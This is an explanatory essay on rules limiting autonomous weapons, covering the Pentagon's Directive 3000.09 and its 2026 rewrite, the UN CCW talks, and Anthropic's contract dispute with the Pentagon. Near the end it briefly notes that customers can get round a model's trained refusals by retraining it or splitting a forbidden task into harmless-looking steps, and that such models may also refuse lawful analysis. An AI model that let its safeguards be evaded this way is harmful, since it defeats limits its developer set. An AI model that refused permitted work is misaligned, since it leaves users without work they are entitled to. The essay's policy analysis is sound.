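A commander who orders a radar hunt works within limits set by others. The armed forces decide which weapons may enter service and for what use. States can agree on common rules, and a software supplier can restrict the use of its software by contract. In 2026 governments, diplomats and companies were arguing over all of these limits.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

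The United States is unusual in publishing how it approves autonomous weapons. The central rule of its Directive 3000.09 is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

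The vagueness is useful because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons. The crew of a defensive gun may exercise enough by choosing when to switch it on and which part of the sky it covers, whereas using a munition that searches farmland requires far more thought about who might be there. But nobody can say how little judgement would break the rule. The rule also doesn't require a person to judge each target. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for approval, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

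The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Officials decide what level is acceptable for each weapon.

Much therefore depends on who those officials are. Unless an exemption applies, three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The table applies the 2023 rules to weapons described earlier, as if American forces wanted to buy each of them now.

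| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy-type munition hunting radars | Yes | It selects its own targets, with no operator supervising it |
| HARM missile fired at a radar the crew has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Drone like the Altius that can work with or without approval of each target | Yes | It has an autonomous mode, even if crews rarely use it |
| Phalanx gun on a crewed ship | No | An operator supervises it while it defends people against incoming objects |
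| The same gun protecting an uncrewed ship at sea | No | A separate exemption covers the supervised defence of uncrewed vessels and vehicles |
| Jammer that selects enemy transmitters | Probably not | It applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment |
| Software that proposes targets to analysts | No | The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapons |
| Mine | No | The directive excludes mines |

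Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review. The exemption for supervised defence is reasonable for a gun that fires at missiles over open water. But it would probably also cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one involved in the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. Even a purely defensive weapon can still need close review by senior officials if it operates in crowded airspace.

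Approval covers a weapon for a particular use. A commander who wanted to point a ship's defensive gun at vehicles on shore and let it choose among them would need a new approval, because the exemption covers only defensive use.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in "cases of urgent military need". The weapon must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver, so a weapon that skipped the senior reviews in a crisis could stay in service long afterwards.

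A law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of each waiver, describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long the waiver should last. The law also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09. However, it doesn't let the committees veto a waiver, and if a new directive abolished the reviews, there would be no waivers to report.

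The public learns much less than the committees do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often, if ever, the reviewers reject a weapon.

### An update due in September 2026

A Defense Department directive binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered such a rewrite in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year.

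The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and the January 2023 version is the latest confirmed to be public.

The memorandum says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", which suggests looser rules. But it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. Read strictly, that requirement would be hard to meet for a munition with no radio link, because nobody can monitor or correct it after launch. The 2023 directive allows such a munition if it ends the engagement when it can't stay within its limits. The update could therefore relax the approval procedure while tightening the requirements for AI-guided weapons.

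In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Marine veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The letter also gives a military reason for careful review, described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). If an American weapon kills civilians or allied soldiers, the host country may close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy has a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

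The update may also change what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring tools now outside the directive under its reviews. But reviewers who examine a few munitions a year can't examine every change to a large targeting network in the same depth, so they would need a way to pick out those that affect who gets attacked.

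Congress could stop the Pentagon from changing the basic rules on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the human-judgement standard and the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, covered systems would have to allow supervision, give people a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and keep records of target-selection data and logic. The draft would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

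A committee draft binds nobody until Congress passes it and the president signs it. The committee also wanted the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would have the operational test office test weapons against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The supervision requirement might be the strictest part. If Congress enacted it without an exception for lost or absent radio links, the original version of the radar munition could not meet it.

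### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to buy equipment and train people that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. Each service would also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

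The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't fully exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon wants legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

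Nothing announced so far exempts the command from Directive 3000.09, though neither of Vincent's reports mentions the directive. The 2023 text applies to the whole department, including every combatant command. But the duty to submit weapons for senior review falls only on the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which already has service-like powers. An updated directive should add the new command to that list, because otherwise its staff and the services could each assume that the other had to submit a weapon.

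The command's way of working may make reviews more difficult than its legal status does. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt weapons in fast cycles, with decisions and money closer to front-line units. Suppose a unit retrains a drone's recognition software every week to keep up with enemy camouflage. No single update changes much, but after 20 weeks the drone may attack objects that the reviewers never considered. The directive requires a new review when a weapon differs substantially from the version that officials approved, so someone has to compare each update with the approved version as well as the previous week's.

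Putting one commander in charge of both buying and using the weapons has advantages too. A headquarters that hears directly from operators could discover faults sooner than a distant procurement office and correct them in every copy. But the same commander would be under pressure to field weapons quickly and would also receive the reports of their problems, which is a reason to keep approval and some of the testing outside the command.

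### What other armed forces have made public

Less is public about how other countries approve these weapons. Some of the best evidence comes from their statements in diplomatic meetings and from what they leave behind on battlefields.

| State | Stated position on the human role | Public evidence of plans or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" | Plans for a network that links sensors, decision-makers and weapons by 2027 |
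| Ukraine | Officially, it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | A manufacturer's account of an autonomous attack in 2024; tests in Crimea |
| Russia | People must keep control, but each state chooses how | Wreckage and code that Ukraine says came from autonomous drones |
| China | In 2018 it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, narrowly defined | Little that shows how its forces delegate attacks |
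| Israel | The law requires reasonable efforts to assess harm, not the ability to foresee a weapon's effects | Target-suggesting software; exports of the Harpy |

Britain's term "context-appropriate" is no more precise than the American "appropriate". The government's planned network, called a digital targeting web, is meant to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. A person in such a network can formally approve every strike and still have only seconds to review each one. Overton raises concerns about human control in these plans and about the ministry's record of counting civilian deaths. The British policy could address some of these concerns by setting a minimum review time or requiring an independent source for each type of attack.

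China's 2018 proposal used a narrow definition, although it sounds stricter than either. It covered only weapons that had several features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch and that they learned and expanded their abilities on their own. A Harpy-type munition with a fixed signal library doesn't learn, so a ban on those terms would not cover it. A state can therefore support a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons defined this way and still build nearly everything it plans to.

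Ukraine's position shows how a national rule can depend on the course of a war. Ukrainian manufacturers have said that an operator commands the final strike, but jamming makes this difficult, and the government has been testing systems that would not need the operator's command. Unless the rule is in a law or treaty, the government can change it as soon as the tests succeed.

### How the UN text reached consensus

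International rules could in principle reduce these differences. In 2023 the CCW's member states gave the expert group its last mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. During its second session in 2024 the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text", a draft that he would keep revising as delegations commented.

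This method got delegations to discuss specific wording instead of giving general speeches. It also let each of them contest every word, because the final report needed consensus. The group adopted the report on 4 September 2026, only after the late deletions described earlier. The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference, the Chair called the result "monumental". According to the United Nations transcript, Austria replied that the outcome was well below its expectations, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human judgement and control.

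At that meeting, France listed limits on significant changes to a weapon's mission parameters among the elements missing from the report, along with reviews of modified weapons and the technical features of tests. This supports the South Korean magazine's account that the rule allowing only people to make such changes was cut. The United States also said that the group had run out of time to agree when and how states should review modifications. The consensus report therefore changes nothing for armed forces on mission parameter changes or reviews of modified weapons, both of which matter a great deal to commanders.

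The elements in the report are not binding, so a state breaks no treaty by ignoring them. Panama stressed that they can't weaken existing law, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They may still be useful as a common vocabulary and as evidence of what 128 parties, including the main military powers, were prepared to accept.

### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The Review Conference in November had to decide what to do next. Most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and during the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

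At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30, the experts' task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the text no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

Jurist reports that the experts will work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the two groups might vote differently on a particular text. The table lists the main positions, drawn from the September meetings and Jurist's account of November.

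| Participant | What it wants | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms and a longer expert process | Experts need more time to work out how existing law applies, and technology and military practice are changing quickly |
| Russia | No new bans or restrictions, and talks only within the CCW | Existing law already applies in full, and these weapons could reduce harm |
| Turkey | Wide national discretion | Each state has its own legal obligations and need not share source code or training data |
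| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, starting from the agreed elements | Many national interpretations would undermine the law, and more discussion won't resolve the remaining disputes |
| ICRC | Binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" | Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people endanger those whom the law protects |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol to the CCW | Nobody wrote the existing laws of war for automated targeting |

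Just before the September report was adopted, Turkey put on record how it interpreted the report. Its position here comes from those statements, which were not about a treaty as such. Turkish industry makes armed drones, including the Kargu-2, so a duty to share code or submit to common reviews would affect the country's exports as well as its army.

Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and the treaty's supporters agree, but they disagree about whether that law is enough. A strike on a radar at noon, when families are beside it, can be lawful or unlawful depending on how an army interprets the duty to take precautions. Agreeing that existing law applies doesn't settle which interpretation is correct. The United States, Israel and Turkey also aren't parties to Additional Protocol I, although customary law binds them to many of the same rules.

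The American worry about timing is also partly justified. If negotiators fixed a technical standard in 2027, armies might have to keep using tests that engineers had already abandoned. But the limits most often proposed, on area, duration and types of target, don't depend on a particular kind of software. States could put those limits in a treaty and leave test methods to an annex that experts revise.

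A vague mandate can still lead to a binding agreement. In 2002 the CCW's members told experts to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions but left its legal status open, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. However, that mandate did use the word "negotiate", and cleaning up after a war interferes with fewer military plans than restricting weapons that armies are now buying.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions took this route and wrote their own treaties. Moving the talks would remove the veto that Russia and the United States hold, but both could stay out of the new treaty, as they did with those two. South Africa wants binding rules but warned in September against moving the talks. India opposes parallel sets of rules and anything that would stigmatise the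 technology.

States may leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of Russia. Those withdrawals were at least public and took months to take effect, whereas a defence ministry can change an internal rule immediately and without announcing it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

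A supplier can set limits that neither the army nor the law requires. The American company Anthropic had safeguards in its Pentagon contract against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon decided that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the two safeguards.

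Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that such weapons might one day prove necessary for national defence, but that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. This objection is narrower than the ICRC's position or the argument from dignity, because good enough test results would remove it.

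The claim also concerned general-purpose models, which can write code and plan over many steps, so it has little bearing on a munition that compares radar signals with a fixed library. It is plausible for a large model that helps a swarm choose targets, because testers will cover only a small part of the ways such a model can respond. Models have improved since February, but better scores on general tasks don't establish an error rate for attacks. Settling the matter would require testing a named model in a defined mission, with decoys, civilians and jamming, and comparing it with trained crews.

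The government argued that a company nobody elected should not choose which lawful operations its customers may carry out. The White House memorandum of June 2026 bases public trust in the military on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from elected leaders to the soldiers on a mission. Soldiers also need to know that a tool will work when they depend on it. If a supplier could switch off a model during a missile attack, people might die because of a contract dispute.

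That last argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a condition that both sides can read before they sign, because the army can reject the condition and buy from someone else. That is harder if only one supplier has a model good enough for the task, which is one reason the memorandum calls for several suppliers.

On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The decision alone doesn't prove that, because removing a supplier's restriction doesn't approve any weapon, and the directive's reviews still applied. But "any lawful use" is a weak substitute for Anthropic's clause, since neither international law nor American policy bans autonomous weapons outright.

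The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The administration also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked both measures, according to Hoodline (2026), whose June account reports no later ruling. A temporary order protects a company while its case continues, but does not decide whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing a military use.

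Meanwhile, the memorandum changed the terms for every supplier. The Pentagon must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that Pentagon personnel depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* treats the policy as a ban on suppliers "pulling the plug".

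It is less clear whether the memorandum forbids a written restriction agreed in advance. A clause that rules out one use doesn't let the company disable anything, but officials could still argue that it "prevents use".

### Can a supplier know how its model is used?

A supplier first has to define what it forbids. Directive 3000.09 has no category called "fully autonomous weapon", and Just Security describes disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. A company and a general could sign the same clause but disagree about whether it covers a drone whose operator can stop each attack but doesn't have to approve it.

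If the model runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can see the requests and may be able to block some of them. If it runs on a classified military network, the supplier may see nothing unless the customer shares the logs. If the army puts a copy of the model on a drone, even the army may lose the logs when the drone explodes.

The requests sent to a model are often not enough to tell whether it is being used in an autonomous weapon. Suppose someone asks a model to rank 40 vehicles by how likely they are to move in the next hour. The request would look the same whether an analyst wanted to know where to point a camera or a program passed the list straight to a group of munitions. Engineers could also use a model to label training images or write recognition software for a weapon that doesn't contain the model. A clause against use "in" autonomous weapons might not cover that work.

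Suppliers can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and unlike a remote switch, this training stays in every copy. But a customer may retrain the model, split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, or complain that the model also refuses lawful analysis. If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer usually has no contract with an army that uses it and no way to take the model back.

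The most workable arrangement would be for the customer to accept duties that someone other than the supplier can check. The contract could define the forbidden use in terms of the directive, require the army to keep logs, and let an inspector with security clearance examine them. The supplier would learn whether the army had kept to the terms without reading any military plans. This arrangement would still depend on the government to allow the inspection, and on a court to provide a remedy if the government refused.

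The ban on unapproved changes also improves safety, because a supplier that silently updated the model could invalidate a weapon's test results. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, so contracts should oblige it to report the fault at once and oblige the army to stop using that version in weapons until someone has assessed the fault.

Makers of ordinary components have even less control. Nvidia could identify its minicomputer in the Russian drones only from photographs of what Ukraine had recovered. The minicomputer has many civilian uses and resellers can still buy it, so refusing to sell it to armies would do little to keep it out of weapons.
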